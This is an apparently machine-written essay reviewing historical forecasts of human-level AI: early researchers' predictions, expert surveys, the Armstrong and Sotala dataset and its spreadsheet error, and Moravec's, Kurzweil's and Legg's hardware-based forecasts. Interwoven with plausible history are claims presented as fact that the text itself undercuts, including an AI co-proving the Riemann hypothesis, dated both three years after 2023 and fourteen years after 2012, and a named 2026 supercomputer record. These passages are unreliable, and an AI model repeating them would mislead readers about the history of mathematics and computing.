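| Legg, year-end post | 2011 | Log-normal, mode 2025, mean 2028 | Human-level AGI | Unchanged from 2009 |
| Legg, interview | 2011 | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Human-level machine intelligence | None given |

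## What the judgement-based forecasts said

Several founders of AI research expected human-level machines within a few decades but gave little explicit reasoning for their dates. Checking their forecasts mostly means finding out what each man said and meant. Surveys, which began in 1972, also record the views of less outspoken researchers.

### Simon, Minsky and the people who doubted them

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years later, in 1997.

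Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers often date it to 1965. Muehlhauser, who read many of the early predictions in context, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980 instead of 1985. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon wrote that comparative advantage would decide whether people or machines did each job. He expected people to keep work that involved rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving and some face-to-face service.

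This reading probably gives Simon too much credit. Under comparative advantage, a person can keep a job that a machine would do better, because the machine is even more useful somewhere else. Simon began his forecast with the word "technologically" and only then turned to the economics, so he was predicting machines capable of any work. The HLMI definition of Grace and colleagues also requires machines to do all of that work more cheaply than people, which Simon did not predict, and neither kind of machine existed in 1980.

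Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but the word "may" makes the forecast hard to call wrong. In 1967 he made a firmer prediction, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s, and he missed it by a wide margin.

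People also quote a much more extreme forecast that Minsky may never have made. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and years later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

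Minsky recalled agreeing at the time with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. The 1967 forecast is the better one to score because Minsky wrote it himself.

I. J. Good's 1965 forecast was more careful. He called an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century "more probable than not". He made this forecast five years before he tied a date to generations of computer hardware. It was wrong, but less so than if he had been sure.

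Other scientists were sceptical at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. When Minsky then bet on what the 704 would eventually be able to read, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked whether he would live long enough to see it. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. A rough hardware estimate would have helped here, since Moravec calculated in the 1970s that even the better computers of that decade were about a million times too slow.

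Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was also on the panel. He suspected that tasks such as recognising patterns or translating languages would need a new type of computer, and that designing it might take deep insights. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Shannon made no calculation either, so early judgement was sometimes good. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI publications contain no predictions about timing, and that the sceptics may have had less reason than the optimists to write down their expectations.

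### The survey of 1972

The first known survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. The question was when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

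| Answer | Share of respondents | Period, counting from 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992–2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

Nearly three-quarters of them expected a longer wait than Simon did. The 42% who said more than 50 years will be right whether human-level AI arrives in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who said 20 to 50 years were too early, but some may have been close. Someone who had 2017 in mind would be nine years early if it arrives in 2026, a small error for a forecast made 45 years ahead.

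The survey came at the end of the optimistic period, when many in the field were starting to see how hard the problem was, so it does not show that most researchers had disagreed with Simon in 1960. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Muehlhauser knew of no other survey on the question until 2005.

### The modern surveys

AI Impacts, the research project behind the surveys of AI authors, lists twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI. One took place at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. People who attend a conference on the subject already think it is worth their time, so their views are a poor guide to what the wider field believes.

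Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked about HLMI in the weaker sense, which covers most professions but not every task. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

Grace and colleagues ran the longest series of large surveys, in which they asked about the stricter version. They surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, using almost the same questions each time. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added four more publication venues.

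| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 2047 |

The researchers calculate these dates from three points given by each person, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. They fit a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's points, average the curves, and take the year at which the average reaches 50%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is therefore slightly wrong to say that the median expert answered 2061. According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, using the median of the curves instead of the mean would change the results a lot, though it is far from clear that this would be an improvement. The wording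 of the question also changes the date by decades.

The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, and Grace and colleagues found no sign that the wider pool of respondents caused the change. But the dates for 32 narrower tasks in the same surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third in a single year, while the dates for the tasks one would expect to lead up to it barely changed. This suggests that the HLMI answer depends heavily on the mood of the field, which is a weakness of forecasts that respondents don't have to build up from separate estimates.

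Grace and colleagues also asked the respondents to imagine that the past decade had seen only half as much of each input to AI progress. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. If they also considered computing costs when they forecast HLMI, their forecasts are not independent of the hardware trend.

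About 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this is normal for such a large survey of specialists, and that the vague invitation and the payments to respondents limited the bias. However, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a representative sample would probably have given a date somewhat before 2047.

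A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues in 2019 gave a median of 2060, close to the 2016 and 2022 results. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. The close match may therefore be partly luck.

Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 they still described the results as coming soon, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. Some narrower groups have since given earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of a group of mostly junior AI professionals expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. In mid-2026, national security professionals surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* gave 2032 as their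 best guess for AGI. An expert panel gave a much later median of 2050 in spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### From too early to too late

Simon's and Minsky's forecasts were decades too early. The recent surveys' forecasts may turn out to be too late, and on some narrower questions they already are. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take until 2045 to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and until 2050 to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, three years after the survey. Because a human mathematician took part, it is debatable whether AI has fully met the survey's condition, but 2050 now looks much too late.

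That is one of the worst misses among 39 tasks, so judging the survey by it alone would be unfair. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at a wider set of forecasts covering the previous 18 months. AI experts had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it by more, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short period, and underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that 2047 is too late a forecast for machines that can do everything.

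If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Simon's forecast was 50 years too early and the 2016 survey's was 31 years too late. If it arrives in 2060, the 2016 survey was almost exactly right. In either case, adding twenty years to the survey's forecast to correct for the over-optimism of early forecasts such as Simon's would have made it less accurate.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to find a pattern in such forecasts. It uses a collection of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that two researchers compiled for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

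Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the 50% year if someone gave one. If someone had predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. This made the predictions easy to plot but lost much of their information. Under the midpoint rule, Solomonoff's range of 2022 to 2076 becomes 2049, which omits his main point that nobody knew how long the theory would take.

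Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be bad at predicting human-level AI. People develop good judgement when they soon find out whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI get almost no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", or steady work whose duration people can estimate fairly well, from insight, which is much harder to date. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed insight. Judging by its age, a solution was probably not close, and one came 14 years later.

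They applied the same distinction to forecasts that use computing power to predict when AI will arrive. A forecaster who does this treats AI as a matter of grind, so the forecast works only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is needed. They found that forecasters often skipped this step. Moravec at least argued that no new insight was needed, claiming that computing power had set the pace of AI research.

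Predicted dates in the collection were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. In the counts, which use 16 to 25 years, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) fell in that range. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. They also plotted 15 predictions that had already failed, and these looked much the same. Forecasters may favour a date about twenty years away because it makes their work seem relevant while leaving little risk that they will be proved wrong during their careers.

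The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. A 1960 prediction that AI was 60 years away, for example, could not yet have failed. The failed predictions were therefore bound to have fairly short horizons.

The predictions gave little support to the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions that could be checked, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

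### The spreadsheet error

The claim about experts and non-experts rests on a mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert, but did have one showing how each person had reached their prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The number of predictions labelled "expert authority" was 62, the same as the number of expert predictions in the paper, and the other 33 matched the number of non-expert predictions. Sotala suggested that the two authors had misread this column, and both agreed that the finding was based on an error.

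The label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave a date without explaining it and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument would have counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others appeared in both groups. The non-experts included Ben Goertzel, who works on AGI, and the experts included Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the label was related to expertise, but not closely enough to show that experts and non-experts give the same dates.

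Armstrong and Sotala accidentally made a comparison closer to the one between judgement-based and hardware-based forecasts. They compared dates that rested on unexplained expert opinion with other dates, many of which came with a model or an argument, and the two groups looked similar. This might mean that people's stated reasons have little effect on the dates they choose, but Grace was wary of reading much into it, because whether someone gives reasons on a particular occasion seems fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives much the same date whether or not he mentions hardware. The comparison also covered only how far ahead the predictions were, and a method that works can give similar dates to one that doesn't.

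### AGI researchers, futurists and everyone else

The forecasts differ clearly by the forecasters' occupation. Armstrong sorted the forecasters into four groups for Grace's correction, and AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates for the same groups from an edited version of the same collection.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
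|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though he warned that the data were very sparse. This pattern, which matches the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, is strong for AGI researchers and futurists but much weaker for other AI researchers, who were almost as likely to predict more than 75 years.

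AI Impacts found that the most optimistic AGI researchers predicted human-level AI only about five years earlier than the most optimistic people elsewhere in AI, but that the gap grew to at least sixty years among the least optimistic. Some of this may be because people made the predictions over a period of at least twelve years. AGI researchers may also know something that others don't, or people who already expect AGI research to succeed may be more likely to go into it. We can't tell which from the medians. The median forecast is 2033 or 2051 depending on who counts as an expert, so a comparison with Moravec's or Kurzweil's dates could come out differently.

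### The judgement-based forecasts in one table

The events differ here too, and the surveys by Grace and colleagues set the highest bar for breadth.

| Forecaster | Year made | Date or range | Event | Stated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1960 (often given as 1965) | By 1980 | Machines capable of any work a person can do | Personal judgement |
| Minsky | 1961 | Possibly within his lifetime (he died in 2016) | Machines surpass people in general intelligence | Personal judgement |
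| Good | 1965 | By 2000, more likely than not | Ultraintelligent machine | Personal judgement |
| Minsky | 1967 | Within a generation, or by the 1990s | Problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Personal judgement |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | 1970 | 1973–1978 | General intelligence of an average person | Disputed; Minsky denied saying it |
| Michie's survey | 1972 | 27% said by 1992; 32% said 1992–2022; 42% said later | Intelligence at the adult human level | Survey of 67 computer scientists |
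| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 50% by 2040–2050; 90% by 2075 | HLMI (most professions) | Survey of four expert groups |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 50% by 2061 | HLMI (every task) | Survey of AI authors |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Median 2060 | HLMI, differently defined | Expert survey |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 10% by 2029; 50% by 2060 | HLMI (every task) | Survey of AI authors |
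| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 10% by 2027; 50% by 2047 | HLMI (every task) | Survey of AI authors |
| IST | 2026 | Best guess 2032 | AGI | Survey of national security professionals |

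## Checking the parts of the older hardware-based forecasts

People can check parts of a hardware-based forecast long before its final date. Moravec's forecast of a humanlike robot by 2040, for example, depends on how much computing $1,000 would buy in the 2020s, which anyone can now look up. A survey answer of 2047 contains no intermediate claims to check before then.

Checking the inputs also shows whether a forecaster reached a good date for good reasons. The formula for the arrival year depends on the requirement R and the budget B only through their ratio, so a forecaster who underestimates both by a factor of 1,000 gets the same date as one who has both right. Moravec seems to have made offsetting errors similar to these, and Kurzweil's date may turn out to be good even though his hardware and software forecasts were wrong.

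### What the money bought

The comparisons below treat one FLOP as equal to one of the forecasters' operations and use each graphics card's speed on ordinary 32-bit numbers, unless otherwise noted. Both choices are debatable, but most of the gaps are too large for the choices to matter.

| Forecast | Speed (operations per second) | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988, $10 million machine | 10¹³ | Before 2010 | Reached by 2003 |
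| Moravec 1988, $1,000 machine | 10¹³ | By 2030 | Reached in about 2009, with graphics cards |
| Moravec 1998, $1,000 machine | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | Reached in about 2025 by a graphics card; ordinary processors far short |
| Kurzweil 1999, $4,000 machine | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2019 | Short by a factor of about 300 |
| Kurzweil 2005, $1,000 machine | 10¹⁶ | 2023 | Still short by a factor of about 200 in 2025 |
| Legg 2009, fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁸ | 2020 | Reached in 2022 |
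| Legg 2009, fastest supercomputer | 10²⁰ | Before 2030 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ in November 2026 |

Moravec did well on prices, though he was too cautious. Virginia Tech met his $10 million target in 2003 with a machine built from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5 million. Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gives the year as 2008 and says Moravec "just about nailed" it, but the fastest supercomputer of 2008 was a hundred times faster than his target. Moravec was even more cautious about personal computers. He allowed until 2030 for them to reach his 1988 target, but the 2009 PC with two graphics cards that Legg described in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* already matched it. That PC probably cost around $2,000, a little over $1,000 in 1988 money.

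By 1998 Moravec had raised the requirement to 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in early 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about that many operations per second. The price is roughly $1,000 in 1997 money, although the buyer still needs a computer to put the card in. AMD's 16-core Ryzen 9 3950X, an ordinary desktop processor from 2019, manages about 750,000 MIPS on a standard test, less than a hundredth of the requirement. It seems fair to count the graphics card, because neural networks run on chips of this kind, but Moravec was imagining a general-purpose computer.

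Kurzweil did much worse. He thought that better computers speed up the design of the next ones, which gives exponential growth, and that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. His appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), fits a curve of this shape to twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then:

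log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

The formula gives 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 in 2023, enough to match Kurzweil's figure for a brain. Its doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2005 to 11 months by 2023. For 2025 the formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ per $1,000, but the RTX 5090 provides about 5 × 10¹³, a thousand times less. Kurzweil's curve rises a millionfold between 2005 and 2025, while the real figure rose about a thousandfold, doubling every two years. Nvidia also advertises a speed of about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ for the whole card, using 4-bit numbers and a shortcut for skipping zeros. Even at that speed, matching Kurzweil's figure for a brain would cost several times $1,000.

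Kurzweil's other dates are no more accurate. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* lists his prediction of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2020, about ten times what his own formula gives for that year. In 1999 he had expected a $4,000 machine to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ by 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro costing over $10,000, which did 1.1 × 10¹³, and puts the shortfall at about 1,000 times. Graphics cards offered more raw speed for the money, and spending about $6,000 on them (the $4,000 adjusted for inflation) would have narrowed the gap to about 300 times.

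Legg's forecast for supercomputers was nearly right at first. He used scores on Linpack, a test in which a computer solves a large set of equations. His forecast for 2020, about 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second, was 2.3 times the score of that year's leader, Japan's Fugaku, which reached 4.42 × 10¹⁷, according to TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling*. The American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in June 2022, scoring 1.102 × 10¹⁸, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022).

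His expectation of 10²⁰ before 2030 looks much worse. The fastest machine in November 2026 was China's LineShine, at 2.198 × 10¹⁸, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The record has doubled once since Frontier and would have to grow another 45-fold in about three years to reach 10²⁰. That ranking included only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history.

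But Linpack requires high-precision arithmetic, which AI does not need. Frontier's score on a mixed-precision test was six times its Linpack score. In 2024 the AI company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each able to do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, or 10²⁰ in total. Legg's forecast was therefore too low for the machines used for AI, though it was too high for the machines on his graph.

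### The end of Dennard scaling

Moravec and Kurzweil both expected computers to improve faster and faster, and heat was the main reason they didn't. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out how shrinking transistors affects their speed and power use. If engineers halve a transistor's length and width, four fit in the space of one. If they also halve the voltage, each transistor can switch twice as fast on a quarter of the power. A chip of the same size then has four times as many transistors and runs twice as fast, but gives off no more heat. This pattern is called Dennard scaling. Moore's law concerns only the number of transistors, so it can continue without Dennard scaling.

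Dennard scaling ended around 2005. At low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, so engineers could no longer reduce voltage in proportion to transistor size. Transistors kept shrinking, but running them faster as well would have overheated the chip. Intel sold a 3.8 GHz desktop processor in 2004, and the iMac Pro of 2019 ran at 3.2 GHz.

In his 1998 essay, Moravec described predictions in 1996 articles that chip progress would last perhaps another ten years, with heat listed among the problems. He replied that engineers had made similar predictions in the mid-1970s, after which progress had sped up. He also expected the pace to "steepen further" and components that exploit quantum interference to replace ordinary transistors, but no such components did. The ten-year prediction was too pessimistic for transistor numbers but about right for Dennard scaling.

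Chip designers responded by adding processors instead of speeding them up. Legg explained in a comment under his 2009 post that the energy a chip uses rises with roughly the square of its frequency, so a designer who cuts the frequency tenfold can run 100 processors on the same power and get ten times the work done. This helps only with jobs that split into many small pieces. Neural networks are well suited to it, and Legg had read of graphics cards training them about 100 times as fast as ordinary processors.

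$1,000 bought roughly 40,000 times as much computing speed in 2009 as in 1997, mostly because of the switch to graphics cards, but only about ten times as much in 2025 as in 2009. The tenfold figure understates the gains for AI, since chip-makers have put much of their effort into low-precision arithmetic. Still, the hardware Moravec forecast for the 2020s arrived on time partly because a different kind of chip made up for a trend that had failed.

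### How much computing a brain needs

In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence on the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy. His main method was to count signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or connections between neurons, and each receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the whole brain needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough with the right software, and thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

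Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ are each within a factor of ten of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. That is a good result for estimates made two decades earlier, though Kurzweil reached his in an odd way. In 2001 he assumed 200 calculations a second at every connection, which is close to a typical neuron's maximum firing rate, though most neurons fire far more slowly. He did not base his dates on his separate figure of 10¹⁹ for simulating each connection in detail.

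Nobody has measured the true value, so agreement with Carlsmith shows only that the older estimates were reasonable. The brain's figure may also not be the relevant one. Yudkowsky argues that a skilled designer could build an equally capable mind with less computing. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do almost everything in parallel, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not always possible. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation. One reader of the dialogue disagreed, thinking the brain was already close to the practical limits.

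Yudkowsky is probably right that the brain isn't the most efficient design possible. But the date of human-level AI depends on the first design that people find, which may be much less efficient than the brain. His argument therefore makes R more uncertain without showing that Moravec's figure was too high.

### Training, running and the budget

The brain estimates cover the computation needed to run a mind, but modern AI systems take far more computation to train than to run. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It does about two operations per parameter for each fragment of a word. At ten fragments a second, that is 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, well under Moravec's figure for a brain. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, according to Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. That is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as the model would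 use if it wrote continuously at that rate for 2,800 years.

A human brain also does a lot of computing as it grows up and is educated, about 10²³ operations in its first 30 years at Moravec's rate or 10²⁵ at Kurzweil's. GPT-4's training exceeded both totals in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but GPT-4 was not human-level under most definitions. Matching 30 years of a brain's computing was therefore not enough to produce human-level AI with the methods of the time.

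Moravec had partly foreseen this. He expected factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in a robot, to work through large sets of training data and then copy the results into many robots. Such a machine would do about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, ten times as many as were used to train GPT-3 and about a sixth as many as for GPT-4. He left the factory machine out of the calculation behind his forecast date. But on his assumption that 10¹⁴ operations a second would cost $1,000, the machine would cost only $1 million, so leaving it out made little difference.

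Moravec's $1,000 budget was a much bigger error. He expected that companies could copy the results of training into many machines. If they can, one expensive training machine can produce the software for any number of artificial workers, which is worth far more than a single worker. AI companies reasoned this way and spent far more than $1,000 on training.

If GPT-4 took about 100 days to train, the hardware averaged about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, around 20,000 times Moravec's figure for the brain. The hardware probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars, several hundred thousand times his $1,000. These two errors work in opposite directions and together change the ratio of R to B by a factor of perhaps 20, or four to five doublings, although either alone would have moved the hardware date by decades. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, Moravec's 1988 dates of 2028 to 2038 will look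 very good, but AI will have come from enormous training runs rather than from researchers using cheap desktop computers.

### Whether the programs followed the hardware

The software lag is hard to grade because it depends on the budget. If human-level AI arrives in 2026, the lag is 23 years counting from the $10 million machine of 2003, but only 1 year counting from the $1,000 machine of 2025. If it arrives in 2030, the lags are 27 and 5 years, and if it arrives in 2060, they are 57 and 35 years.

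Gwern argued in 2020 that Moravec's forecasts "are holding up". As he read them, cheap computing would allow insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and the first sub-human systems in the 2020s, and GPT-3 had appeared on time. GPT-3's design was simple and already two years old, and most of its improvement over GPT-2 came from making the model 117 times larger. This is good evidence that more computing can produce new abilities without a new idea, but researchers first had to find a design that kept improving at that size.

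AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs why Kurzweil expected neuroscience to supply the software in time. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, and working models of the brain seemed to follow soon after the data became available. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never estimated how many years this would take at that rate, so the software might still have arrived too late for his forecast.

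Language models came from training neural networks on huge amounts of text. Early ideas about neurons influenced their design, but detailed brain scans did not. The $1,000 hardware Kurzweil predicted was also not yet available when models began to pass ordinary Turing tests in 2025. He could still win his bet on the strict test in 2029, in which case his date would be right even though both steps of his argument had failed.

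Hardware and software are easier to separate in chess, because people can run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Christiano commissioned an experiment comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. He avoided the newest programs, which contain neural networks, so that computing used in development would not affect the result. With the later software, a team could have won in 1995 using about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used. With later hardware and the old software, it could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much. By this measure, hardware improved much more than software did.

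The answer reverses if the goal is to play as well as the best program of 2015. Each doubling of speed helps an old program less than the one before, and no realistic amount of hardware brings it up to the later standard. Another participant in the discussion sketched an explanation based on a rough fit to the graphs. If playing strength grows like log(log(compute)) + t, where t is time and stands for steady software progress, and compute grows like eᵗ, then strength is log t + t and its growth rate is 1/t + 1. The hardware term, 1/t, dominates early on but shrinks, while the software term stays at 1. Chess may be unusual, but the example shows that hardware can matter more for catching up with a past standard without mattering more for reaching a new one, which is what every forecast of human-level AI was about.

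The experiment also weakens Moravec's use of Deep Blue to check his brain estimate. He inferred from its 3 million MIPS that Kasparov used a thirtieth of his brain's power on chess. If better software had let Deep Blue play as well with a fiftieth of the computing power, the fraction would have been about 1/1,700. Christiano thought better software would have reduced the computing power Deep Blue needed by much more than a factor of 50.

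### Yudkowsky's objection and Shulman's reply

Yudkowsky's main objection is that people cannot predict when AI will arrive from a hardware trend alone, even an accurate one. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how quickly knowledge of algorithms improves, and how much computing AI needs at each level of knowledge. People can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they know little about the second and almost nothing about the third, and a large enough error in any of them ruins the forecast. He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were known to be exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows the starting IQ.

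The dialogue's imaginary Moravec replies that a hundredfold error would shift his date by only about seven years. That is correct if computing power doubles every year, but it assumes that the right algorithms already exist or will turn up when the hardware does. Without them, the computing power required might be a billion times larger, which would shift the date by far more than seven years.

Shulman, the researcher who had questioned Legg's confidence in 2009, defended Moravec in the discussion that followed. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. In attempts to separate the causes of progress, including the chess experiment, hardware tended to account for the larger share. More computing power also helps researchers find algorithms by letting them run more experiments. He concluded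 that forecasters should model all the inputs but give most attention to the one that changes most. Shulman thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". He granted that AI's abilities were years behind Moravec's forecasts and that Moravec had failed to foresee the end of Dennard scaling, but said the AI boom was happening at about the amounts of computing power Moravec had pointed to.

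Others in the discussion were not persuaded. One pointed out that even a constant number of researchers keeps making discoveries, so algorithms can improve even when the number of researchers grows slowly. The same critic doubted that a 1960s-style chatbot could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of hardware. A defender of Shulman's view replied that more computing power helps each algorithm only within a certain range, and that a new algorithm mainly extends that range. On this view, most progress comes from hardware, and researchers find the next algorithm soon after it becomes useful.

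The disagreement is over whether researchers reliably find the next algorithm soon after they can afford to run it. If they do, L is short and fairly steady, and Moravec's method works. Progress since 2021 favours Shulman, because companies have kept using more computing to build much more capable models. But this doesn't settle the matter, because one family of algorithms kept working throughout that period, and Moravec could not have known in 1988 that such a family would exist. His method gave roughly the right period for a boom, but Yudkowsky is right that it could not have given the year.

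### The forecasters' other predictions

At the end of 2011, Legg made a nearer-term prediction that an impressive "proto-AGI" would exist within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. At the end of 2019, separate systems had rudimentary versions of these skills, but no single system combined them. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It used one network to play video games, caption images, hold conversations and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it did not process sound. If Gato counts, Legg's eight-year forecast was between two and three years late. That is a respectable result, though he was partly predicting his own work, since he had co-founded DeepMind.

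He was less successful at predicting methods. In 2009 he guessed that within ten years techniques such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis would lead to models that could act as the cortex of an AGI. Powerful learned models existed by 2019, but the most important ones used the transformer, a 2017 design he had not named.

Moravec's 1998 essay predicted the order in which machines would match human skills, as well as the dates. He pictured these skills as a landscape that rising water slowly covers, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The order has held up well for mathematics and robots, since a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis while robots still lag. Conversation is the exception, because chatbots passed for people in text well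 before machines could do most physical jobs.

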